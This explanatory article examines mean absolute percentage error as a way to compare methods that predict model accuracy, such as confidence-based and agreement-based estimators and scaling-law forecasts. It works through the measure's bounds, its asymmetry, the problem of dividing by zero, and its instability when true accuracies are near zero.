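# Mean absolute percentage error for comparing methods that predict model accuracy

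## What a performance estimator is and how its errors are scored

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) measures how far a set of predictions falls from the true values. It divides the size of each error by the true value before averaging, so an error of 10 on a true value of 100 counts as much as an error of 1 on a true value of 10. Forecasters have long used it for quantities such as sales, and some machine-learning researchers use it to compare performance estimators, which are methods that predict a model's accuracy on data or tasks where nobody has measured it.

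Accuracy here is the share of answers that a model gets right. People want to predict it in two situations. In the first, the model exists and has new inputs to work on, but nobody has the correct answers for them. In the second, the questions and answers are ready, but the model hasn't been trained, and a developer wants to know how accurate it will be before paying to train it. The methods for the two situations have little in common, but researchers score them in much the same way.

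### Predicting accuracy on unlabelled data

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier trained on another hospital's scans. The patients and the scanners differ, so the accuracy measured on the old scans may not hold for the new ones. This kind of difference between the data a model was trained and validated on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The hospital could check the accuracy by labelling a sample of its own scans, but that takes money and specialists' time. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe estimators that instead predict the accuracy from the trained model, some labelled validation data from the old distribution, and unlabelled data from the new one.

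Most classifiers give a probability for every possible class, and the highest of these is the model's confidence in its answer. The simplest estimator, average confidence, uses the mean confidence over the new data as its estimate of accuracy. This works only if confidence matches how often the model is right on the new data. Neural networks often don't meet this condition, and *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) calls average confidence alone an unreliable estimate.

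The same paper introduced difference of confidences, which takes the accuracy on the validation data and subtracts the fall in average confidence between the validation data and the new data. Say a classifier gets 90% of validation examples right with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence on the new data is 80%. Confidence has fallen by 14 points, so the estimated accuracy on the new data is 76%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the same calculation as measuring the model's overconfidence on the validation data, here 4 points, and subtracting it from the average confidence on the new data. The method assumes that overconfidence does not grow under the shift.

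Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, estimates accuracy as the share of new examples with confidence above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff so that the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy, here 90%. If 70% of the new examples are above the same cutoff, the estimate is 70%. ATC doesn't treat confidence as a probability, and only requires that the number of examples above the cutoff stay close to the number of correct answers.

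Agreement-based estimators need several models. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, so computing it requires no labels. Naive agreement uses that share as its estimate of accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that for many shifts, a plot of models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data gives nearly a straight line, and the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks fall near the same line. Both axes use the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The paper's ALine-S method fits the line to the agreement rates and uses it to estimate each model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. ALine-D also uses how often the model agrees with each of the others on the new data. This gives one equation per pair of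 models, and the system has a unique solution only with three or more models.

Their figures for CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of a standard set of small photographs, show how close the two lines can be. The agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 90% accuracy on the original photographs, it gives an estimate of 81.4%, while the line through the true accuracies gives 80.6%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line well. This shared failure is useful in practice because a user can check the agreement plot on unlabelled data before trusting the estimate.

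Each of these methods has to assume something about the shift, because Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for all shifts without such assumptions. A change in the inputs may mean that some kinds of input have become more common while the right answer for each stays the same, or that some classes have become more common while the inputs within each class look as before. The same classifier would have different accuracies in these two cases, but the unlabelled data can fit both. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which estimators do well on the shifts that occur in practice.

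*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which measures accuracy on labelled examples after giving more weight to those that resemble the new data. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues blend the classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose image model and use the result in place of the missing labels. They compare their method with average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC, which remain the usual baselines.

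### Forecasting a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To forecast a model's benchmark score before building it, developers train much smaller versions, measure their scores, and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. They then read the predicted score off the curve at the size of the planned model.

Accuracy is an awkward thing to extrapolate. A language model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model puts on the correct text, falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Accuracy tends to sit at the level of random guessing, then climb, then level off. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, therefore predict in two steps. They trained 16 small "ladder" models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and fitted this curve for the loss on each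 benchmark's correct answers:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (pieces of words). The other five symbols are constants that the fit determines. An S-shaped curve then turns loss into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

Here a, b, k and L₀ are the fitted constants. The N and D of a planned model give its predicted loss, which in turn gives its predicted accuracy. The targets were models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the whole ladder used about 1% of the computing power used to train them. The two-step predictions of accuracy missed by about 4 points on average, compared with more than 30 points when accuracy was predicted from N and D in a single step.

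In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), the second step instead predicts the error rate averaged over many tasks, which decreases exponentially as loss falls. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does not use loss and fits a power law relating the logarithm of accuracy to training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the accuracy histories of public models. The network predicts how a new model's accuracy will continue from its earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training). Other methods use public models' scores across many benchmarks to place the models on a common scale of ability.

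Extrapolating from small models requires a trend in their scores, and there is no trend if they all score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the benchmark easier, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution, so that small models score above zero. The researchers fit one curve to model size and amount of help together, then use it to predict the large model's score with no help. Even where a trend exists, it may not continue. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark performance extrapolate reliably.

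### From many misses to one number

To compare estimators, researchers need the true accuracies. In studies of distribution shift, they use labeled test sets and withhold the labels from the estimators, using them only to check the estimates. In forecasting studies, someone trains the large model and runs the benchmark. The "true" accuracy is still measured on a finite test set, so it has sampling error. With 500 questions and an accuracy around 40%, its standard error is about 2 percentage points.

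Each case pairs a model with a test set and has one true accuracy and one estimate from each estimator. Shift studies can have a great many cases. Li and colleagues used ten source datasets, trained each network from three random starting points, and saved copies at different stages of training. One of their test collections, CIFAR-10-C, has 95 test conditions (19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths). Forecasting studies usually have far fewer cases. Bhagia and colleagues had 16, from two target models on eight benchmarks.

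No reader can take in hundreds of separate misses, so papers report a summary number for each estimator, often one per dataset. Write y for the true accuracy in a case, ŷ for the estimate, and n for the number of cases. The absolute error is the size of the miss in percentage points, and the absolute percentage error (APE) is that miss as a share of the true accuracy:

absolute error = |ŷ − y|

APE = |ŷ − y| / y × 100%

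The two summary measures are plain averages of these:

MAE (mean absolute error) = (sum of the n absolute errors) / n

MAPE = (sum of the n APEs) / n

If a model's true accuracy is 40%, an estimate of 50% is off by 10 points, and its APE is 10/40, or 25%. If the true accuracy is 2% and the estimate is 12%, the error is again 10 points, but the APE is 10/2, or 500%. Over these two cases, the estimator's MAE is 10 points and its MAPE is 262.5%.

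Comparing the invented estimator above (A) with a second invented one (B) shows that the choice of measure can decide which scores better. B estimates 60% in the first case and 3% in the second.

| | Estimate when the truth is 40% | Estimate when the truth is 2% | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 50% | 12% | 10 points | 262.5% |
| Estimator B | 60% | 3% | 10.5 points | 50% |

By MAE, A is slightly better. By MAPE, B is better by a factor of five.

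Both measures are in use. Garg and colleagues, Baek and colleagues, and Li and colleagues report MAE. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which extends the ALine methods to large pretrained models, reports MAPE, with one figure for each estimator on each dataset. In forecasting, Bhagia and colleagues use the APE formula but call it "relative error". Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) write in *DataDecide* that work on scaling laws typically reports either relative or absolute error. They also check how often the predictions pick the better of two options.

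Papers print a percent sign after both MAE and APE, so the two are easy to confuse. An MAE of "5%" means the estimates miss by 5 percentage points on average, while an APE of 5% on a model with a true accuracy of 40% means a miss of only 2 points.

### Why divide by the true accuracy

There are decent reasons for wanting a relative measure, even though it can score a 10-point miss as a 500% error. Two points matter more at 4% accuracy than at 90%. A model that solves 6% of a set of hard problems instead of 4% solves 50% more of them. If someone can rerun the model until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same independent chance, the expected number of attempts falls from 25 to about 17. Going from 90% to 92% barely changes that number. MAPE reflects this difference because it scores a two-point miss as a 50% error when the true accuracy is 4% and as a 2.2% error when it is 90%.

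People who predict other quantities reason the same way. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022), on predicting how long programs take to run, considers relative error more appropriate than absolute error when the values span several orders of magnitude. *COMMAND* (2022), on predicting how much security features slow software down, contrasts two predictions that are both off by 10 points. One is twice the true value, and the other is 310 where the truth is 300. The first is clearly worse, and only a relative measure registers it. (Its authors nonetheless prefer absolute error when values come very close to zero.)

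The other reason to use a percentage error is to combine results into a single score for an estimator. These results come from both easy and hard tasks, and sometimes measure different quantities. *Pimp My LLM* (2026) reports both MAE and MAPE for predictions of a language model's energy use and its accuracy. Percentages are useful for energy because errors in units of energy can't be averaged with errors in points of accuracy. Accuracies already share a scale, so the argument for percentages there has to rest on difficulty, since a point on one task may not be worth the same as a point on another.

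*DUMB* (2023), a benchmark for Dutch language models, objects to plain averages of model scores because they treat a point as equally meaningful on every task. The same objection applies to averaging the errors of performance estimators. However, *DUMB* divides by the errors a model still makes, while MAPE divides by its accuracy. In *DUMB*'s figures, one more point removes about 20% of the remaining errors in part-of-speech tagging but about 3% in causal reasoning. A point therefore counts most near 100% accuracy under *DUMB*'s method, and most near zero under MAPE.

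Dividing an estimate's error by the true accuracy can give a very different result from dividing it by the true error rate. Suppose the true accuracy is 95% and the estimate is 96%. The estimate is off by about 1% of the accuracy, but by 20% of the error rate, which is 5% rather than the estimated 4%. MAE is one percentage point in both cases. Someone who wants a relative measure therefore doesn't necessarily want MAPE, which divides by the accuracy. MAPE is much better suited to someone who cares how often a weak model succeeds than to someone who cares how often a strong model fails.

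## The range of percentage error when the true value is an accuracy

An accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a sensible estimate of one won't either, so the APE has a maximum. This maximum depends on the true accuracy and is very large for weak models. Sales, by contrast, have no upper limit, so a sales forecast can be too high by any percentage.

### The largest possible error

Write a for the true accuracy as a fraction, so that 40% is 0.4, and ŷ for an estimate between 0 and 1. The APE, also as a fraction, depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the truth:

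APE = |ŷ/a − 1|

If the estimate is too low, ŷ/a is less than 1 and the APE is 1 − ŷ/a. This can't exceed 1, or 100%, and it reaches 100% only when the estimate is zero. If the estimate is too high, the APE is ŷ/a − 1. The highest possible estimate is 1, which gives the largest possible APE:

1/a − 1 = (1 − a)/a

The largest percentage error an overestimate can produce is 100% times the number of wrong answers the model gives for each right one. A model with 4% accuracy gives 24 wrong answers for each right one, so overestimating its accuracy can produce an error of up to 2,400%.

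| True accuracy | Largest underestimate | Its APE | Largest overestimate | Its APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 points | 100% | 10 points | 11% |
| 50% | 50 points | 100% | 50 points | 100% |
| 10% | 10 points | 100% | 90 points | 900% |
| 4% | 4 points | 100% | 96 points | 2,400% |
| 1% | 1 point | 100% | 99 points | 9,900% |

Overestimating the accuracy of a strong model can add very little to MAPE. If every model in a test has a true accuracy of 95%, an estimator that always outputs 100%, regardless of the data, has a MAPE of 5.3%. A small MAPE on strong models is therefore weak evidence that an estimator is good.

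A model that guesses at random among k equally common options is right 1/k of the time, and the largest possible APE for that accuracy is (k − 1) × 100%. That is 100% for a yes-or-no task, 300% for multiple-choice questions with four options, and 99,900% for ImageNet, a standard image dataset with 1,000 categories. Most models beat guessing, so errors near these limits are rare, but APEs can still be much larger on a task with many categories than on a yes-or-no task.

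Some estimators can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1. Difference of confidences, for example, gives −10% if the validation accuracy is 30% and average confidence falls by 40 percentage points. The percentage error of an underestimate can then exceed 100%. Replacing negative estimates with 0 and estimates above 1 with 1 restores the limits on percentage error and moves those estimates closer to the true accuracy.

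### What a mean above 100% proves

If an estimated accuracy is between 0 and 1, its APE can exceed 100% only when the estimate is more than double the true accuracy. *Error measures*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, makes the same point about sales. Because the estimate is at most 1, an APE above 100% also requires a true accuracy below 0.5.

The same reasoning turns a published MAPE into a fact about the models behind it. Let M be the MAPE as a ratio, so that 150% is 1.5. An average can't be larger than every number that went into it, so at least one case has an APE of M or more. If M is greater than 1, that case must be an overestimate, and the largest APE an overestimate can have is (1 − a)/a. So for that case

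(1 − a)/a ≥ M, which rearranges to a ≤ 1/(1 + M)

The inference fails when M is 1 or less, because underestimates alone could produce that average. If every model has 90% accuracy and every estimate is zero, M is 1, although no model has an accuracy of 50% or below.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* includes several MAPEs above 100%. On fMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images in more than 60 categories, naive agreement has a MAPE of 141.31%. An agreement rate can't exceed 1, so the bound applies, and at least one model in that test had a true accuracy of 41.4% or less. On a blurred version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, average confidence has a MAPE of 109.73%, so at least one model had a true accuracy of 47.7% or less. In one experiment on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, ALine-S has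 a MAPE of 120.85%, and the corresponding limit is 45.3%.

These limits are loose because a case reaches the limit only if its estimate was 100%. If the highest estimate is c, the limit is c/(1 + M) instead of 1/(1 + M). For example, if no agreement rate on fMoW-WILDS was above 70%, then some model there had an accuracy of 29% or less.

The bound is also a quick way to catch misprints. The OfficeHome table with the 120.85% has an entry of "3078" for models that the researchers trained on real-world photographs, each on a different random subset. If that figure is correct, at least one estimate was more than 31 times the true accuracy, so the true accuracy was at most 3.1%. Guessing among 65 equally common objects would give an accuracy of about 1.5%, and even for a model that bad, the estimate would have to be about 49%. This is possible, but the other eleven entries run from 9.95 to 120.85,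 all with two decimal places, so the intended figure was probably 30.78.

### An estimator that always answers zero

An estimator that predicts zero accuracy for every model has an APE of a/a, or 100%, on each model whose true accuracy a is not zero. Its MAPE on any set of such models is therefore also 100%. It uses no data and does not distinguish between models.

It would still have had a lower MAPE than naive agreement on fMoW-WILDS. The agreement rates there were much too high as direct estimates of accuracy, but they contained information about how the models would do on the new images. ALine-S, which also uses agreement rates, has a MAPE of 7.29% on that dataset.

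An invented case with three models shows how a useful estimator can lose to zero.

| True accuracy | Estimate | APE of the estimate | APE of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 400% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 80% | 85% | 6.25% | 100% |
| **MAPE** | | **144%** | **100%** |
| **MAE** | | **10.3 points** | **41.3 points** |

The estimates put the three models in the right order and are fairly close for the two stronger ones. Almost all of the MAPE comes from the weakest model. Zero is the better estimate for that model, since it misses by 4 points and the method's estimate misses by 16. But MAPE is a strange summary of the three cases, because it rates predicting zero for every model as the better method.

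MAE can also rank the always-zero estimator above a real method. The estimator's MAE equals the average true accuracy, which is 41.3 points here but would be only 2 points for a set of models that each solve 2% of a very hard benchmark. On that benchmark, a method that overestimates by 3 points has a larger error than the always-zero estimator on both MAE and MAPE. Unlike MAE, MAPE gives the always-zero estimator the same score on easy and hard tasks.

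An accuracy estimate that is not too high has a percentage error of at most 100%, which it reaches when the estimate is zero. A method whose estimates are always positive and never too high therefore has a MAPE below 100%, however far off they are. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, warns that choosing methods by MAPE systematically favours those that predict too low.

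### The dispute over asymmetry

Forecasters have argued for decades about whether MAPE treats high and low estimates unequally. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, compared six error measures on 191 economic time series. They objected that MAPE penalizes forecasts above the actual value more heavily than forecasts below it. For example, the percentage error of a low forecast can't exceed 100%, while that of a high forecast has no limit. This objection follows from arithmetic, and their experiments didn't test it. When they ranked forecasting methods by each measure and compared the rankings with a consensus of all six, MAPE had the highest average correlation with the consensus, 0.90.

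The statistician Rob Hyndman, in the post *Errors on percentage errors* on his blog Hyndsight, traces the complaint to a 1985 book by Armstrong, who wrote that the measure has "a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". In 1993 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis said that equal errors give a larger percentage error when the forecast is above the actual value than when it is below. In his example, a forecast of 100 is off by 33% when the actual value is 150, and a forecast of 150 is off by 50% when the actual value is 100.

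The trouble with this example is that it swaps the forecast and the truth, so the two errors have different denominators. Goodwin and Lawton, in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999), replied to the critics of MAPE. If the actual value stays at 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both cost 10%. They also showed that the proposed remedy, a "symmetric" MAPE that divides by the average of forecast and truth, does treat these two forecasts differently. (Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, lists further problems with it.)

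Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, stated the asymmetry backwards, as Hyndman admits. They wrote that the heavier penalty falls on positive errors, but forecasters define the error as the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. In his textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman correctly puts the heavier penalty on negative errors. Hyndman (2025) reviewed the history in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, for the journal *Foresight*. In the blog post, he argues that the debate isn't particularly useful, because the problem at hand determines whether symmetry matters and whether to measure errors in percentages at all.

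Whether percentage error treats overestimates and underestimates equally depends on which pairs of estimates are compared. If the true accuracy is 40%, estimates of 30% and 50% are both off by 10 points, and both have a percentage error of 25%, as Goodwin and Lawton would expect. Estimates of 20% and 80% are both off by a factor of two, but their percentage errors are 50% and 100%. In general, an overestimate by a factor of k has an error of k − 1 times the true value, and an underestimate by the same factor has an error of (k − 1)/k times the true value, so the overestimate's error is k times as large. For a factor of ten, the errors are 900% and 90%.

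Ratios are often the natural way to compare estimated and true accuracy for weak models. Someone who reruns a model with a true accuracy of 2% until it succeeds needs 50 independent attempts on average. An estimate of 4% would lead them to expect 25, and an estimate of 1% would lead them to expect 100. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of two, but the first has an APE of 100% and the second an APE of 50%. Running out of budget halfway may well be worse than having some left over, in which case the larger penalty for the overestimate is appropriate, but it is a distortion if the two mistakes do equal harm. This matters little for strong models, because an estimate can't exceed a true accuracy of 90% by more than a factor of 1.11.

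An overestimate and an underestimate of the same number of points give the same percentage error, but sometimes only one of them is possible. If a model's true accuracy is 4%, a 10-point overestimate gives an error of 250%, and a 10-point underestimate is impossible. At 95%, only the underestimate is possible, and its error is 10.5%. Armstrong and Collopy's point about the bounds therefore holds for models with less than 50% accuracy. Above 50%, underestimates have the higher maximum percentage error.

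### Replacing accuracy with error rate

The same miss can be a small share of a model's accuracy and a large share of its error rate, so computing MAPE on one or the other can change which estimator has the lower MAPE. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 90% and 10%. Estimator X predicts 85% and 10%, while estimator Y predicts 90% and 15%. X is off by 5 points on the strong model only, and Y is off by 5 points on the weak model only.

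| | MAPE on accuracy | MAPE on error rate | MAE on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator X | 2.8% | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Estimator Y | 25% | 2.8% | 2.5 points |

On accuracy, X's one miss is 5 points out of 90, or 5.6%, which averages to 2.8% over the two models. Y's miss is 5 points out of 10, or 50%, which averages to 25%. On error rate, the strong model has the small denominator, so the two scores swap. With the same estimates, either estimator can therefore score better by a factor of nine, depending on whether accuracy or error rate is used.

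The miss in points stays the same, and only the denominator changes, from a to 1 − a:

APE on error rate = APE on accuracy × a/(1 − a)

The multiplier is 9 for a model with 90% accuracy, 1 at 50%, and 1/9 at 10%. A reader can convert the APE of a single case with this multiplier, but can't convert a published MAPE without the true accuracy of every case.

The limits also swap when the percentage error is calculated on the error rate instead of the accuracy. Overestimating accuracy means underestimating the error rate, so the percentage error is at most 100%. Underestimating accuracy can give a percentage error of up to a/(1 − a), where a is the true accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy, an accuracy estimate of zero gives a percentage error of 900%. An estimator that predicts perfect accuracy for every model scores exactly 100%. A MAPE above 100% means that the test included a strong model,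 since at least one model must have an error rate at or below 1/(1 + M), where M is the MAPE written as a fraction.

*Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that percentage errors assume a unit with a meaningful zero, and Armstrong and Collopy make the same point. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit don't meet this condition. A forecast of 20°C when the true temperature is 10°C is off by 100%, but in Fahrenheit the same forecast is 68° against 50°, which is off by 36%. Accuracy and error rate both meet the condition, since a model can get no questions right or none wrong, so the condition doesn't determine which to use. With multiple-choice questions, the score from random guessing is a third possible zero. If there are four options, the true accuracy is 30% and the estimate is 35%, the 5-point miss is 17% of the accuracy, 7% of the error rate and 100% of the 5 points by which the model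 beats guessing.

Most of the studies described so far predict accuracy, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) predicts error rates. It groups the scenarios by true error rate, computes the MAE within each group, and averages the groups with equal weight, so that if detectors do well in most scenarios, those scenarios don't dominate the MAE and hide poor estimates in the difficult ones. MAPE on the error rates would have made this problem worse, because dividing by a small error rate gives the easy scenarios even more weight. MAPE on one minus the error rate would have shifted weight toward the difficult scenarios. The grouped measure gives the same result for error rates and accuracies, because the absolute errors and the groups stay the same.

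## What happens when true accuracy is near zero

The largest possible percentage error, (1 − a)/a, grows without limit as the true accuracy a approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. Weisstein's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error* defines MAPE only for nonzero true values and describes it as unstable close to zero.

Models sometimes get every question wrong. This can happen to a model on a set of hard mathematics problems with written answers, or to a weak model on a short test through bad luck. Accuracies slightly above zero also cause problems. The average percentage error may never converge, however many cases a study adds, and a test of ordinary length can't measure such accuracies precisely.

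### Dividing by zero

Suppose a model's true accuracy is zero and an estimator predicts 2%. The APE is 2/0, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, classify as infinite. If the estimator correctly predicts zero, the APE is 0/0, which they classify as undefined. One such case makes a whole study's MAPE infinite or undefined. Anyone who computes MAPE therefore needs a rule for zeros, and the rules in use differ.

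De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, treat the error as infinite when the true value is zero and the prediction is not, and set 0/0 equal to 1. This is convenient in proofs because always predicting zero then gives an error of exactly 100%, whatever the true values are. But it is an odd rule for scoring estimators, because a correct prediction of zero counts as a 100% error.

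Most software avoids an infinite result by replacing the zero with a tiny number. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, the manual page for *mean_absolute_percentage_error* warns that the function returns a large value instead of infinity when a true value is zero. Its example has true values of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and predictions of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The result is 112,589,990,684,262.48, where 1 means 100%. Without the prediction whose true value is zero, the MAPE is 0.114, or 11.4%.

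The large number comes from one line in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._regression*, which divides each error by the true value or by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, whichever is larger. That constant is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the standard 64-bit format, so it does not depend on the data. Dividing the error of 0.1 by it gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁴, which the function then averages over four cases.

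A finite MAPE can mislead more easily than an infinite one because it still allows a ranking. Take 100 models, one of which has a true accuracy of zero. Estimator P predicts 1% for that model and twice the true accuracy for all the others. Estimator Q predicts 2% for that model and is exactly right about the other 99. P's MAPE is about 4.5 × 10¹¹ and Q's is about 9 × 10¹¹, so P appears to be twice as good, because the error on the zero-accuracy model is so large that the other 99 make no visible difference.

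TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* sets a minimum denominator as scikit-learn does, but uses a different constant. Yohou's *MeanAbsolutePercentageError*, from a smaller forecasting library, adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator by default. A fixed constant also makes the result depend on the units. Percentage errors are normally the same whether accuracy is entered as a fraction (0.02) or a percentage (2), but when the true value is zero, entering the estimates as percentages makes the error 100 times as large.

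The remaining option is to leave out cases where true accuracy is near zero. The *mean_absolute_percentage_error* function in mlproject, a research codebase, excludes every case with a true value below 0.00001, and its documentation warns that the resulting score does not represent all the data.

| Rule | APE when the truth is 0% and the estimate is 0% | APE when the truth is 0% and the estimate is 2% |
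|---|---|---|
| Plain arithmetic | undefined | infinite |
| De Myttenaere and colleagues | 100% | infinite |
| scikit-learn | 0% | about 9 × 10¹⁵ % |
| Yohou | 0% | 2 × 10⁸ % |
| mlproject | left out | left out |

Baygin and colleagues tried two of these rules on the same ten predictions, each exactly 1 too high. One of the true values was zero. The scikit-learn function returned 4.5 × 10¹⁴, and leaving out the zero gave 0.432. About half of that 0.432 comes from a single prediction, which has an error of 200% because its true value is 0.5. Baygin and colleagues ask authors to report which rule they used for zeros.

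Leaving out cases where true accuracy is near zero gives the most believable mean absolute percentage error, but it also removes some of the worst overestimates. If an estimator predicts 30% accuracy for a model that can't solve a single problem, that error isn't counted.

### A study that lost one of its nine processes

Sometimes a whole category of data disappears in this way. In forecasting, this happens with products that sell only occasionally and so have zero sales in many periods. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* gives the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers as an example and stresses that such series are not unusual.

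Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, encountered this problem when testing TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google released in August 2026 for forecasting time series. They were forecasting future values in a series, not predicting model accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same. They generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes and compared TimesFM-3 with five classical methods on the next 12 values of each.

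One process simulated occasional demand, with a 30% chance of a sale in each period. The chance of sales in all 12 forecast periods is about one in two million, so almost every such series includes a zero among the values to forecast. MAPE was undefined for all 800 series, so the MAPE results exclude this process. The researchers had chosen values well away from zero for the other processes, and had adjusted two of those processes for this reason before making any forecasts.

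The process missing from the MAPE results was also the one on which the choice of measure mattered most. The study's main measure, mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides the forecast errors by the average error of a simple rule on the earlier part of the series. By MASE, TimesFM-3 had 22% to 27% less error than the best classical method, but a forecast of zero sales had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3. By a version of MASE that uses squared errors, TimesFM-3 did worse than the best classical method at every series length.

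Ebrahim and colleagues also write that MAPE changes the ranking on a seasonal process, but they compare MAPE averaged over four series lengths with MASE at each length separately. By average MAPE, a rule that repeats the value from 12 steps earlier comes first and TimesFM-3 second. By MASE, an automatic statistical method, AutoARIMA, comes first on all but the shortest series. Averaging MASE over the four lengths gives the same order as MAPE, with 1.03 for the simple rule, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for AutoARIMA. AutoARIMA's very large error on the shortest series raises its average.

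The same averaging changes the order of the six methods on two of the other seven processes with MAPE results. First place changes on only one of those two, where the top methods are within 2% of each other on both measures. The study is therefore good evidence that zeros can remove an important case from a comparison, but weak evidence that MAPE reorders methods when the true values stay far from zero.

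### An infinite average without any zeros

MAPE can be unstable even when no true accuracy is exactly zero. If true values near zero are common enough, the expected MAPE is infinite, which means the average tends to grow without limit as a study adds cases.

An estimator gives the same estimate m to all models it can't distinguish, even if their true accuracies a differ. When a is much smaller than m, the APE is roughly m/a, so the average APE depends on the average of 1/a. De Myttenaere and colleagues proved that the expected APE is finite for every choice of m exactly when a has no chance of being zero and 1/a has a finite mean. If either condition fails, every estimate except zero has an infinite expected error.

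Whether 1/a has a finite mean depends on how quickly low accuracies become rare. The proof cuts the range from 0 to 1 into slices, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, and in general from 1/(k + 1) to 1/k. Within slice k, the value of 1/a is between k and k + 1. The mean of 1/a is therefore finite exactly when this sum is finite:

1 × P(slice 1) + 2 × P(slice 2) + 3 × P(slice 3) + …

Here P is the chance that a true accuracy lies in the slice. Suppose accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that 10% of models are below 10% accuracy and 1% are below 1%. Slice k then has P = 1/(k(k + 1)), and the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

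If the chance of an accuracy below e is instead e², only 1% of models are below 10% accuracy and 0.01% are below 1%. The terms of the sum become (2k + 1)/(k(k + 1)²), which shrink about as fast as 2/k², so the sum is finite. The mean of 1/a is 2. An estimate of 50% for every model has an expected MAPE of 50%, whereas the same estimate has an infinite expected MAPE when accuracies are evenly spread.

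The difference is easier to see from how much each range of true accuracy adds to the expected MAPE of an estimator that always predicts 50%.

| True accuracy | Share of models, even spread | Added to MAPE | Share of models, e² rule | Added to MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 106 points | 0.99% | 8.0 points |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 114 points | 0.0099% | 0.9 points |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.09% | 115 points | 0.0001% | 0.09 points |

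If true accuracies are evenly spread, each range has a tenth as many models as the one above it, but their percentage errors are about ten times as large, so each further range adds about the same amount to the MAPE. A study's MAPE is finite as long as no true accuracy is zero. But a larger study will usually include lower accuracies, and in this example its MAPE would typically rise by roughly 115 points for every tenfold increase in the number of models. Two research groups could test the same estimator on the same kind of models and get very different MAPEs because one group tested more of them.

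A good estimator can avoid this. If its estimates are always within a factor of two of the true accuracy, no APE exceeds 100%, however low the accuracies are. The theorem applies to the variation in true accuracy that the estimator doesn't capture, so an estimator that gives suitably low estimates for very weak models may have a finite expected MAPE where a cruder one does not.

Real studies measure accuracy on finite tests. On a test with n questions, the lowest accuracy above zero is 1/n, so the APE of an estimate between 0 and 1 can't exceed 100(n − 1)% unless the model scores exactly zero. If the answers are independent, a model with accuracy a scores zero with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, which is above zero for any imperfect model. The expected MAPE against measured accuracies is therefore infinite for every imperfect model and every estimate above zero. The chance of a zero is negligible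 for a model with 80% accuracy on 500 questions (less than 10⁻³⁴⁰), but it matters in practice for weak models on short tests.

### Noise in the measured accuracy

A model with 2% accuracy has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting all 50 questions on a test wrong. Its measured accuracy is then zero, so an estimator that correctly predicts 2% has an infinite percentage error. Bringing the chance of a zero score below 5% takes about 3/a questions, where a is the model's true accuracy. For this model, that is 150 questions.

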